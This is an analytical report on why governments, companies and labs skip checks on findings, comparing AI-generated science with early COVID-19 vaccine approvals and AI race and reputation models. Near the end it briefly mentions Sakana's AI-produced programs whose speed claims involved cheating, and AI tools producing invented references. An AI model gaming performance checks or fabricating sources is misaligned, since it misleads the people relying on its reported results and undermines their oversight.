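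China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 and put science first among six areas where it wants to spread AI. Its target is for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A target like this rewards use, whether or not the results are right. But in a December 2023 guide to responsible conduct, China's science ministry had already told researchers not to use AI-generated references without verifying them. That rule is more specific than anything in Trump's Genesis order, though it is harder to tell how strictly Chinese institutions enforce it.

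The European Commission followed in October 2025 with a strategy for AI in science. It promised €600 million to give researchers access to computing power and planned to double the European Union's research funding for AI. These are spending targets, so meeting them doesn't require a laboratory to announce a discovery by a certain date. The Commission's guidelines on generative AI, first issued in 2024, make researchers responsible for the output they publish but aren't binding. The EU's AI Act, one of the world's strictest AI laws, exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

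All three governments have set numerical goals for speed, use or spending, but none has set one for the share of AI-generated findings that someone confirms. They leave the checking largely to scientists and journals, whose capacity to do it is growing more slowly than the number of papers.

### Why a government might relax early, or hold out

Rivalry is a weaker reason to skip checks in open science than in weapons research. American scientists can read and use any correct result that Chinese scientists publish, and the United States gains by having waited if a result turns out to be wrong. The argument for haste is stronger when the winner can keep the result secret or patent it, as with a new chip or a fusion reactor.

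Political deadlines matter more. The goal of doubling scientific productivity is due in late 2035, nearly seven years after Trump's term ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 40 points when a wrong finding comes to light, which is equally likely to happen in any of the next ten years. As before, skipping the check gains 2 points and the check catches 80% of errors. The government as a whole gains by skipping the check only if fewer than 2/(0.8 × 40), or 6.25%, of findings are wrong. An official who will leave in two years can expect only a fifth of the loss, 8 points, and gains by skipping the check unless more than 31% of findings are wrong.

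A government can also change its own rules, whereas a company or university can't change a regulator's requirement to run a test. The executive branch can relax internal guidance in a day, but it needs the legislature's agreement to relax a statute. For example, the Pentagon's new board can't waive requirements set by law, and Kennedy's department could not ignore the condition that Congress had attached to its grants.

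Different parts of a government also want different things. Kennedy's department published invented references while one of its agencies, the National Institutes of Health, was paying laboratories to repeat important experiments. The White House set the deadlines for Genesis, and scientists at the laboratories wrote the advice on earning autonomy. These conflicts slow a government down, but they usually give someone inside it a reason to look for mistakes.

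Governments therefore seem most likely to relax their checks early in reports that justify decisions they have already made, because errors there rarely cause visible harm. They have much stronger reasons to keep checking when they approve products. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, began refusing to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Kelsey received a presidential award, and in 1962 Congress began to require proof that medicines work. People blame regulators for approving harmful drugs, but patients who suffer because a good drug arrives late seldom know that the delay was the cause.

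## COVID-19 vaccines in 2020: who approved before the final trials

The COVID-19 pandemic made the harm from late approval much easier to see, because thousands of people were dying of the disease every day while regulators waited for evidence about the first vaccines. Between June 2020 and January 2021, an army, several governments, young biotechnology companies and some of the world's largest drug makers each had to decide whether to go ahead before the final trials.

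None of these decisions depended on a finding by AI. But the institutions were judging similar products against the same disease in the same months, which makes the effect of their incentives on their choices easier to see than in the AI cases. The final trials also eventually took place, and their results show how the early decisions turned out.

### What the three phases can show

Vaccine developers check safety and dose on a small group in phase 1. In phase 2 they measure immune responses, such as antibodies in the blood, in a few hundred people. In phase 3 they give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and count how many in each group fall ill. The Chinese company CanSino's trials had 108, 508 and more than 44,000 participants, according to WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing of Convidecia COVID-19 Vaccine*.

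Only phase 3 trials give good evidence that a vaccine prevents disease. Antibody levels were weaker evidence, because in 2020 nobody knew how many antibodies a person needed for protection. A vaccine from the German company CureVac produced antibodies in early trials but was only 48% effective in phase 3, just below the usual 50% standard.

In the phase 3 trial of Russia's vaccine, Sputnik V, 1.3% of the people who received a placebo caught COVID-19. At that rate, about one in a group of 76 unvaccinated people would catch it, so a trial of 76 people can't establish whether a vaccine protects anyone. It can also miss serious harm. If a vaccine injures one person in 100, there is a 47% chance that none of the 76 volunteers will be injured. Even phase 3 trials did not reveal the rare blood clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which regulators discovered only in 2021, after millions of people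 had received it.

### China's army and Russia go first

On 25 June 2020 China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, approved CanSino's vaccine for military use for one year. Liu and Woo (2020), in *CanSino's COVID-19 vaccine candidate approved for military use in China*, report that the company would not say whether soldiers could refuse it, citing commercial secrets. Earlier that month China had offered two other experimental vaccines to employees of state-owned firms who were travelling abroad.

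The army had results from phases 1 and 2. It was also judging a vaccine that one of its own research institutes had developed with CanSino. CNN (2020) reported that almost half the recipients in a published trial had developed a fever, and that China claimed to have recorded no infections in its army. American observers doubted that claim. If it was true, soldiers had little to gain in the short run from an unproven vaccine.

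China's civilian regulator gave the vaccine conditional approval eight months later, on 25 February 2021, when phase 3 data were available. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts its efficacy at 57.5%, with an uncertainty range of 39.7% to 70%. The trial found no statistically significant protection in people aged 60 and above. Few soldiers are that old, but older civilians were the most likely to die of COVID-19. WHO found no safety concerns after the company had distributed more than 58 million doses.

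On 11 August, Russia's health ministry became the first in the world to register a COVID-19 vaccine. The Gamaleya Institute, a state research centre in Moscow, had tested the vaccine, Sputnik V, in two trials of 38 people each, without placebo groups. The review *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies* reports that the trial results were published on 4 September, more than three weeks after registration.

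Russia's registration of its vaccine allowed more limited use than headlines suggested. *Russia’s Approval of a COVID-19 Vaccine Is Less Than Meets the Press* (Science, 2020) explains that the certificate covered "a small number of citizens from vulnerable groups", including medical staff, and barred wide use until 1 January 2021. Few people could benefit from the vaccine before some phase 3 results arrived. President Vladimir Putin nevertheless said the vaccine had "passed all necessary steps".

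Russia came first because it registered Gamaleya's vaccine at an earlier stage of testing than several competitors had reached. Meduza's *The first vaccine that wasn't* (2020) lists Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech, AstraZeneca and three Chinese developers as having already started phase 3. Svetlana Zavidova, who heads an association of Russian clinical research organisations, told *Science* that she felt "only shame for our country". She had asked the ministry the day before the registration to wait for a proper trial.

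According to Scientific American's *Russia’s Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety*, the head of a state-backed investment fund said that 20 countries had already asked to buy a billion doses. He was promoting the vaccine, and these were requests rather than firm orders, but his claim suggests that Russia hoped being first would bring foreign sales.

### Nine companies promise to wait

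On 8 September the chief executives of nine Western drug companies pledged to seek approval only after "demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study". The signatories listed in Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge* include large companies such as Merck, Sanofi and Pfizer, as well as BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax, none of which had won approval for a vaccine before.

The companies gave up little by signing the pledge as long as regulators kept their usual standards, because none of them could sell a vaccine in the United States without satisfying the FDA. But *Science* had reported growing concern that President Trump would press the agency to authorise a vaccine before the election on 3 November. Dyer (2020) notes in the *BMJ* that, a week before the pledge, seven drug industry chief executives had published an open letter about political considerations. The signatories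 of the pledge had promised not to take advantage if the FDA gave way. The promise also reassured each of them that the other eight would not get ahead by applying early.

The pledge did not specify how long a company had to follow its volunteers. On 6 October, the FDA asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half the participants had to have been followed for that long. It also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020), and the two requirements made authorisation before the election unlikely.

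RAPS reported the release of this guidance under the headline *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Officials told New Hampshire Public Radio that the White House had only been reviewing the document, not blocking it. Trump called the rules "just another political hit job" in a tweet quoted by Roll Call.

*Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, by two of the agency's vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), explains the choice of two months. Side effects that vaccines plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and assess them. It also gives an early sign of whether protection fades, since some of the first antibodies peak within two to four weeks. Krause and Gruber warn that a shorter period "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorisation.

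The FDA also postponed part of its safety check until after the public began using the vaccines. Unlike Russia, it first required evidence that they prevented disease, and it published its reasons. Krause and Gruber write that the agency generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up before full approval, and that the trials of one shingles vaccine followed people for a median of more than three years. WHO had proposed three months for its own emergency list. According to an FDA summary (2020), the agency's outside advisers broadly agreed that it should require at least two months, though some thought that was too short.

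The wait was short for the fastest company. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine appeared more than 90% effective, based on 94 cases of COVID-19. *A Chinese vaccine maker says it’s inoculated 1 million people* (McGregor, 2020) reports that Pfizer then waited for more safety data and expected to apply to the FDA on 20 November, 11 days after the announcement. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December and the United States on 11 December.

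### Who followed the early approvals

China extended vaccination to civilians on 22 July but disclosed this only a month later, as Global Times' *China launched urgent use of COVID-19 vaccines in July* (2020) confirms. The Japan Times (2020) describes a programme using three experimental vaccines, two from state-owned Sinopharm and one from the private company Sinovac. The programme began with essential workers but soon grew. By November Sinopharm had vaccinated nearly a million people and had briefly let students going abroad apply online. By the end of the year China had given about 4.5 million emergency doses, according to The China Project's *China ramps up COVID-19 vaccinations, approves Sinopharm shot* (2021).

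Chinese officials replied to critics that all recipients had volunteered and understood the risks, and that they had received no reports of severe side effects. Without a placebo group or published data, the lack of reports was weak evidence of safety. China also had few infections by then, which made the vaccines less urgent at home and forced its companies to run their phase 3 trials abroad.

One of those trials was in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which on 14 September became the first foreign country to approve a Chinese vaccine. McGregor (2020), in *China’s controversial emergency-use program for COVID vaccines is going global*, reports that the UAE authorised Sinopharm's vaccine for front-line workers while the trial was still running. Officials cited strong antibody responses and a safety review. Sinopharm had by then tested the vaccine on about 31,000 volunteers, so the UAE had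 much better safety evidence for its decision than Russia had.

In December the UAE fully registered Sinopharm's vaccine. The country's Ministry of Health and Prevention cited an interim analysis that put its efficacy at 86%. Three weeks later Sinopharm announced a figure of 79% and didn't explain the difference, according to Fortune (2020).

India approved two vaccines on 3 January 2021. The Press Information Bureau's *Press Statement by the Drugs Controller General of India (DCGI) on Restricted* (2021) sets out the evidence for each. The Serum Institute's Covishield, a version of AstraZeneca's vaccine, had shown 70.42% efficacy in foreign trials with 23,745 participants. Covaxin, developed by the Indian company Bharat Biotech with a government research council, had early results from about 800 people. Its phase 3 trial had injected about 22,500 volunteers with no sign of danger, but had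 produced no efficacy figure.

India's regulator justified allowing Covaxin as an extra option, especially against mutant strains, but only in "clinical trial mode". According to The Quint, officials later dropped that condition. India then suffered a wave that peaked at more than 400,000 cases a day, so people who had received Covaxin early probably benefited.

The table compares the evidence behind each early approval with the later results.

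| Date | Early approval | Evidence at the time | Later efficacy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2020 | China's military: CanSino | Phases 1 and 2, 616 people | 57.5% |
| 22 July 2020 | China, emergency use: Sinopharm and Sinovac | Early trials; phase 3 only beginning | 79% for Sinopharm; 51% to 84% for Sinovac, depending on the country |
| 11 August 2020 | Russia: Sputnik V | Early trials, 76 people | 91.6% (disputed) |
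| 14 September 2020 | UAE: Sinopharm | Antibody and safety data; phase 3 under way | 86% |
| 3 January 2021 | India: Covaxin | Early trials, about 800 people; phase 3 safety data | 77.8% |

All these vaccines met the 50% standard, but their success doesn't make the early approvals good gambles, because the authorities had little more evidence than CureVac had before its vaccine fell short. The case for approving Covaxin was stronger than the case for Sputnik V, because India had more safety data and would soon need every dose it could get.

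### What Sputnik V's trial found

Gamaleya began its phase 3 trial on 7 September 2020, less than four weeks after the registration. Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2021) published the interim results in *The Lancet* on 2 February. They randomly assigned 21,977 adults in Moscow, three-quarters of them to the vaccine, and neither the volunteers nor the staff knew who received it.

From the day of the second dose, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people (0.107%) caught COVID-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 (1.265%) in the placebo group. Logunov and colleagues put the efficacy at 91.6%, with a range of 85.6% to 95.2%. Serious medical problems were about equally rare in the two groups.

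In May *The Lancet* published *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V phase 3 trial*, a letter by outside scientists (Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues, 2021). They found a table whose figures didn't add up and a chart in which the vaccinated group grew by 100 people between day 10 and day 20. Gamaleya had also changed the trial's main measure ten days after the trial began, from infections after the first dose to infections after the second. The change may be innocent, because a two-dose vaccine should work best after both doses, but Gamaleya had not published its reasons or the full trial plan.

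The most serious objection is that the reported efficacy was suspiciously similar across age groups. It was between 90.0% and 92.7% in all five, although there were only 16 infections among the vaccinated volunteers. Judging by the placebo group, about 190 of these volunteers would have caught the disease without a vaccine, or 38 in each age group if the groups were equal. One infection more or fewer would then change a group's efficacy by 2.6 percentage points, almost the full range across the groups. In simulations reported by Chemistry World, results this uniform appeared in fewer than one trial in 1,000.

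Critics pointed out odd repetitions in the data from Sputnik V's earlier trials. A reporting mistake, invented data or extraordinary luck could have produced them, and only the individual patient records could show which. The developers replied that the pattern was strange but true. Vlassov (2021), in *Sputnik V and Russia’s covid-19 vaccine race*, writes that many scientists asked for the raw data from those trials and, as far as he knew, none got an answer. For phase 3, the developers promised to share data only after the trial and with the approval of several parties, including a "security department".

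The doubts don't show that the vaccine failed. A leaked internal report contained further discrepancies but gave no reason to question the vaccine's overall safety or efficacy, according to The Moscow Times' *Leaked Sputnik V Report Shows More Inconsistencies in Clinical Trial Data*. Researchers in Hungary, which used Russian, Chinese and Western vaccines, later estimated from national health records that Sputnik V was about 86% effective against infection, close to their figure for Pfizer's vaccine. Gamaleya had no control over this comparison, but it is rough because people had not received the vaccines at random.

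### Whether the early approval damaged trust

Scientists warned in August 2020 that a rushed vaccine would make people more suspicious of vaccines in general. In February 2021, after the *Lancet* paper appeared, the independent pollster Levada found that 62% of Russians did not want Sputnik V, up from 58% in December. No comparable poll shows how many would have refused the same vaccine after a normal approval, so the early registration may have caused much of this reluctance or very little.

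The evidence from India is also inconclusive. Fortune's *WHO grants emergency authorization to India COVID-19 vaccine Covaxin* (2021) reports that the early approval increased hesitancy about the vaccine and the start of the country's vaccination campaign. But the campaign continued, and Indians had received more than 100 million doses of Covaxin by November 2021, though a supply shortage may have left many people with no other vaccine to choose.

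More than 70 countries approved Sputnik V, relying on its published efficacy of 91.6%, Health Policy Watch reports. Late deliveries then hurt Russia's exports, so it is harder to attribute poor sales to distrust.

The Czech medicines agency said in April 2021 that it lacked the data to reach a decision on Sputnik V. Slovakia complained that its doses didn't match those supplied elsewhere, but approved the vaccine anyway, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Russian’s Sputnik V Controversy On Raw Data*. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, started reviewing the vaccine but never recommended it. WHO inspectors found problems at a factory that made Sputnik V, and WHO never added the vaccine to its emergency list.

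WHO listed Covaxin on 3 November 2021, after repeatedly asking Bharat Biotech for more information. The following week, *The Lancet* published the results of the phase 3 trial, which had 24,419 participants (CIDRAP's *India's COVID vaccine shown 78% effective in phase 3 trial*). Like Russia with Sputnik V, India had approved Covaxin before its phase 3 trial was complete, so early approval alone did not prevent a WHO listing.

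### What carries over to AI-generated science

Few AI-generated findings are made during an emergency. Thousands of people could die in a month without a vaccine, while discoverers of a theorem or a new material usually lose little beyond credit if it is delayed by a month. Governments may therefore be less willing to skip a check on an ordinary AI finding than they were to skip one on a vaccine. But vaccines are also regulated much more strictly, whereas nobody needs a licence to publish an AI-written paper or to train a model with a method that an AI agent proposed.

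Regulators' rules seem to have mattered more in 2020 than the kind of institution. Moderna and Novavax each depended on one product, which might have tempted them to rush, yet they made the same promise as Merck and Pfizer to wait for phase 3 data before seeking approval. All four needed approval from the same regulators. CanSino and Sinovac supplied vaccines before phase 3 was over because their government allowed it. A startup selling AI-generated findings in a field without a regulator has no such reason to wait, unless its customers demand evidence.

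China, Russia and India gave early approval to vaccines that their own state institutes or state-owned companies had helped develop. The exception was Sinovac's vaccine in China. The UAE had hosted the trial of the vaccine it approved. These governments may have known more about the vaccines than outsiders did, but they also stood to gain prestige and exports from them. An AI company deciding whether to trust its own system's research is in a similar position, as is an energy department judging the results of its own Genesis Mission.

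The vaccine makers finished their phase 3 trials, partly because foreign regulators and buyers wanted the results. An AI-written government report rarely has a customer who insists on a second test. A check also becomes harder to do well once people rely on the finding. After the first authorisations, Pfizer and Moderna offered the vaccine to volunteers who had received the placebo, because it seemed wrong to leave them unprotected. The companies then lost most of the comparison group they needed to measure long-term effects. In Russia, Putin had already said publicly that the vaccine worked by the time the state-owned Gamaleya institute analysed its trial, so the institute would have had to contradict him to report that it didn't.

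## When one institution's shortcut spreads and when it discredits the practice

After China's army and Russia approved COVID-19 vaccines before their final trials, the UAE and India also approved vaccines early, while nine Western drug makers promised to wait. It is hard to say how much any of them was reacting to the Chinese and Russian approvals, because the UAE was already hosting a trial and the drug makers faced pressure from President Trump.

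A shortcut by a prominent institution generally gives its rivals reasons both to copy it and to avoid it. While the shortcut appears to work, rivals that still check lose time, customers or credit. That raises G, what they would gain by skipping the check. If the shortcut fails in public, rivals learn that their own findings may be wrong more often than they thought, which raises their estimate of p, the chance of an error. Customers and regulators may also punish the next mistake more heavily, which raises L, the loss when an error gets through.

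The table follows one rival through these changes. The numbers are invented, and the check catches 80% of errors throughout.

| Situation | G | p | L | Value of the check (p × 0.8 × L) | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks | 2 | 10% | 40 | 3.2 | Check |
| A competitor's shortcut seems to work | 4 | 10% | 40 | 3.2 | Skip |
| The shortcut fails publicly | 4 | 15% | 60 | 7.2 | Check |

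Either the rise in p or the rise in L would have been enough on its own to make the rival check, since each makes the check worth 4.8. But a smaller scare that raises p to 12% and leaves L at 40 makes the check worth only 3.84, so the rival keeps skipping it.

Even the larger failure doesn't permanently restore the rival's earlier caution. If better AI later reduces errors to 8%, the check is again worth 3.84 and the rival drops it. Before the competitor's shortcut, when G was 2 and L was 40, the rival would still have checked at that error rate.

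### Why teams in a race cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

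A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

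s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table applies the model's formulas to μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks. Information also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival does so to stay ahead.

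More teams can also make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations began much as the model predicts, with a rumour that someone else had already solved two Millennium problems. Hill and Stein's finding that biologists rushed the most contested protein structures also fits the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with AI models as players, a safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe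 move by 1.5, but unsafe moves add to a risk that the player bears later. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. People who fell behind tended to choose unsafe moves. The data did not support the comparison between higher and lower risk that the researchers had planned in advance, so a player's position in the race may matter more than the size of the risk.

Later theory is less clear about the effect of information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace. This differs from Armstrong's model, in which teams make one choice and have no agreement to protect. Firms that have both slowed down presumably want to see that the other isn't speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy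 can hinder trust.

Catalini and colleagues describe the race between rival states as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down to improve safety immediately loses ground, and both do the minimum. Hegseth makes a similar case for speed at the Pentagon, but he assumes that capabilities developed in a hurry will work, and the US Navy fought for 22 months with a torpedo that often failed.

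### Release early, or let a rival go first

In the race model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. But a wrong scientific finding usually does the most harm to the institution that relied on it and to its customers, while rivals can learn from the mistake. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics paper, allows for this in a model of two companies deciding when to release an AI product.

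Each company can release its product in the first of two periods, or test it privately in the first and release it in the second. After a first-period release, everyone learns whether the product is safe, and the company withdraws it if it isn't. A safe product always passes the private test, but an unsafe one may pass too. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters. The two products also tend to share faults, because AI companies build on similar systems.

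Competition can then lead both companies to release early even though they would earn more in total if both waited. In an invented example, a safe product earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, and 55% of products are unsafe. A company that releases alone in the first period loses an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If both release, they share the market and lose 0.05 each.

The first company to release gains an advantage later if both products turn out to be safe. Suppose that happens 33% of the time, the private test is perfect, and the first company keeps 75% of the market instead of 50%. Its advantage is then worth 0.25 × 0.33, or about 0.08. That is less than the 0.10 needed to justify releasing while the other company waits, but more than the 0.05 needed if the other releases too. The companies may therefore both wait or both release, depending on what each expects of the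 other. Choi and colleagues attribute release by both to "fear of missing out". If the first company could keep 90% of the market, the advantage would be worth 0.13 and both would release early whatever they expected. At 60%, it would be worth 0.03 and both would wait.

A larger first-mover advantage makes premature release more likely. Shared faults do too, because they raise the chance that both products are safe and the companies end up competing. Higher liability doesn't fully solve the problem, because even if it aligns the companies' joint interest with society's, each company may still release too early to stay ahead of the other.

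The model can also produce too much caution. If private tests are poor and the products are similar, a rival's release is the best test available, and each company may wait for the other to release first. Countries that approved Sputnik V based on its published efficacy similarly benefited from Russia's decision to go first.

Choi and colleagues assume that a product's danger becomes apparent by the end of the first period. Many scientific errors take much longer to surface. In those cases, a rival that waits learns nothing useful but still loses its share of the market, so a long feedback delay should strengthen the pressure to copy the shortcut.

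### Why one first mover may have a hundred followers or none

The companies in these models are alike, but real institutions differ in how much they would gain or lose by following a first mover. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. In its example, a crowd of 100 people who might riot has one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

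If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot shrinks from 100 people to one.

An institution's threshold is the number of rivals that must skip a check before it does too, and it follows from the break-even comparison. Suppose each rival that skips raises G by 0.5 for everyone else. The institution in the first row of the opening table has a check worth 3.2 and a G of 2, so it skips once three rivals have raised G to 3.5. A similar institution with an L of 60 has a check worth 4.8 and skips only after six rivals have. If no institution has a threshold of 1 or 2, none will follow a single first mover.

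Nobody knows these thresholds in any field of science, and a survey of institutions' average willingness to drop a check would not show whether one of them could set off the rest. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives an extreme case in which all 100 people have a threshold of 1. They are far more willing to act, on average, than Granovetter's crowd, but nobody starts. A startup with a few weeks of money left could be the first to drop a check.

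Macy and Evtushenko also found that the outcome is easier to predict when people behave a little randomly, sometimes acting before their threshold is reached or failing to act after it. With the lower of their two main noise levels, someone with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of joining a single rioter, so a small gap in the thresholds rarely stops a riot for long. The effect is stronger in larger groups. The spread of a shortcut should therefore be easier to forecast among thousands of academic labs than among the few companies that build the leading AI models, where the outcome may depend on one chief executive.

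### How one failure can damage everyone's reputation

In Granovetter's model an early rioter can only encourage others to join, but an institution that stops checking early can also put others off doing the same if it fails. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) explains why the damage to its reputation may spread to institutions that did nothing wrong. Outsiders see only part of what each member of a group has done, so they also judge each member by how the group has behaved. A customer who can't tell which laboratories check their AI systems' findings will trust all of them less after one fails.

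Distrust can outlast everyone who caused it. In an earlier version of the paper, Tirole (1993) illustrates this with an example about corruption. For one period cheating is unusually profitable, and people who could have stayed honest cheat. Because this spoils their records, they have less to lose by cheating again. The public can't reliably tell them from newcomers and distrusts both, so newcomers gain little from honesty and start to cheat as well. A brief crackdown doesn't end the distrust.

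A public failure may therefore lower L instead of raising it. If customers come to distrust every laboratory that uses AI, a careful one has less reputation left to protect. In the third row of the opening table, an L of 30 instead of 60 would make the check worth only 3.6, which is less than the G of 4, so the rival would keep skipping it. Institutions have more reason to resume checking if they can prove they did it. A company can publish a Lean file for a proof, but a biology laboratory has no equally convincing way to show that it repeated an experiment.

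### What retractions do to neighbouring research

In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) measured how far the damage spreads when a journal retracts a paper. They collected 1,104 biomedical papers retracted by 2009 and found others on the same topics with PubMed's "related articles" feature, which relies heavily on subject keywords chosen by professional indexers. They kept only those published before the retraction that shared no author with the retracted paper. For comparison, they used the papers printed immediately before and after each related paper in the same journal issue.

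After a retraction, related papers lost 5.7% of their yearly citations relative to comparison papers. The retracted papers lost 69%. The loss for related papers grew over the following years, with no sign of recovery. Publication of new papers on the topic also fell, and government funding fell by more.

The reason for the retraction made a large difference. Related papers lost nothing measurable if the retracted results were still valid, as when a publisher had printed an article twice. When the results were invalid, related papers lost 7.8% after deliberate deception but nothing on average after an honest mistake. The loss was also greater in fast-growing fields, at 14.4% compared with 3.4% elsewhere. AI-generated science is growing fast too, so a fraud might do it more harm than average.

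Scientists at companies stopped citing the retracted papers as readily as academics did, but they cited other work in the same field about as often as before. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that academics avoided the tainted field partly to protect their own standing, whereas company scientists cared more about whether a line of research could still lead to a product. If the same holds for AI, a scandal would discourage university laboratories more than drug makers.

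A scandal can stop good research. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the journal *Science* retracted his paper, South Korea cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some researchers elsewhere left the field. In late 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims contained useful insights.

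The more recent *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) also finds a loss of citations. It defines harm as the gap between the expected and actual citations to papers connected with retracted work, and attributes this harm to a mechanism it calls "attention escape". But fewer citations don't mean more checking, and none of these studies measured whether the scientists who stayed in a field began to check their results more carefully.

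They also measure blame attached to a topic, while a failed AI shortcut would raise doubts about a method used in many topics. There is less evidence on methods. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that papers using AI methods have higher retraction rates than other papers in every field but one, yet the use of AI has surged across disciplines. Most readers may not know about the higher rate, or may blame the individual papers rather than the method.

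### What followed each case

The table compares what happened after the best-known shortcuts. It can't establish that later institutions acted because of the earlier ones.

| First mover | When outsiders found a problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's approval of Sputnik V, 2020 | Doubts about the data within months, but no clear failure | India approved Covaxin before its final results; nine companies pledged to wait |
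| Berkeley's A-Lab, 2023 | Within weeks | The US government planned more AI-run robotic laboratories |
| Sakana's speed claims, February 2025 | Within a day | Other researchers continued the work but looked for cheating |
| MAHA report, May 2025 | After a week | The same department published invented references again in 2026 |
| OpenAI's Erdős claim, October 2025 | Almost at once | AI companies went on announcing mathematical results |
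| Anthropic's rewrite of Bun, May 2026 | 19 known faults by July | GitHub also used AI for a large rewrite, with more human review |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | No error found in the theorem | Anthropic announced a proof that no mathematician had checked |

None of the exposed mistakes led institutions to give up AI in that kind of work. Critics mostly blamed the institution: Sakana for not examining its fastest programs, OpenAI's staff for not asking Bloom, and Kennedy's department for not looking up its sources. Rivals that use the same methods have good reason to agree, because blaming the institution doesn't cast doubt on their own work. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) found that scientists who had a paper retracted lost 10% of the citations to their earlier work, compared with 5.7% for other people's papers on the same topic,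 though the samples differ.

One institution's failure should discredit the practice when other institutions share the fault that caused it. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company that sees a rival's product fail raises its estimate of the chance that its own is unsafe. If that estimate was 10% and the correlation between the products is 0.5, it rises to 55%. Even a correlation of 0.06 raises it to about 15%, the figure in the opening table. Laboratories that produce and review findings with the same AI models should expect a high correlation, so a failure at one is a strong reason for the others to check their own findings.

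Whether a shortcut spreads also depends on how quickly its faults are exposed. Outsiders caught Sakana's error in a day, before any competitor could lose business to the company. Merck sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it, so rivals could see the drug's revenue well before they saw what it would cost Merck. Software falls in between, since a security fault may stay hidden until many companies have adopted the same practice.

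Someone outside the institution also has to check its work. *Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) models a scientist who chooses how carefully to work and a colleague who chooses whether to check. If everyone worked carefully, colleagues would gain nothing by checking and would stop, and scientists could then be careless without being caught. Some poor work therefore remains in every equilibrium of the model, and if nobody finds errors in a field, the reason may be that nobody is checking.

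Suppose careless work is wrong half the time, a check takes a colleague 2 units of effort, and exposing an error brings a reward worth 10 units of effort. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 40% of scientists are careless, since 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, and carelessness settles at that level. If AI reduces the effort of a check to 0.5 units, it settles at 10%. When many people could check, each may leave the work to the others because they would have to share the credit. Outsiders can't examine the Pentagon's classified findings, however easy checking becomes.

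Rivals have more reason to follow a first mover, even if they expect some embarrassments, when it gains something lasting. Credit for a theorem is permanent, so OpenAI keeps it however long people take to read the proof. That helps explain why neither Anthropic in November nor OpenAI a few hours later waited for readers. Russia gained much less from registering early, because late deliveries hurt its exports. The MAHA report's invented references gave other governments nothing to compete with, so the later cases look like the same carelessness with the same tools rather than imitation.

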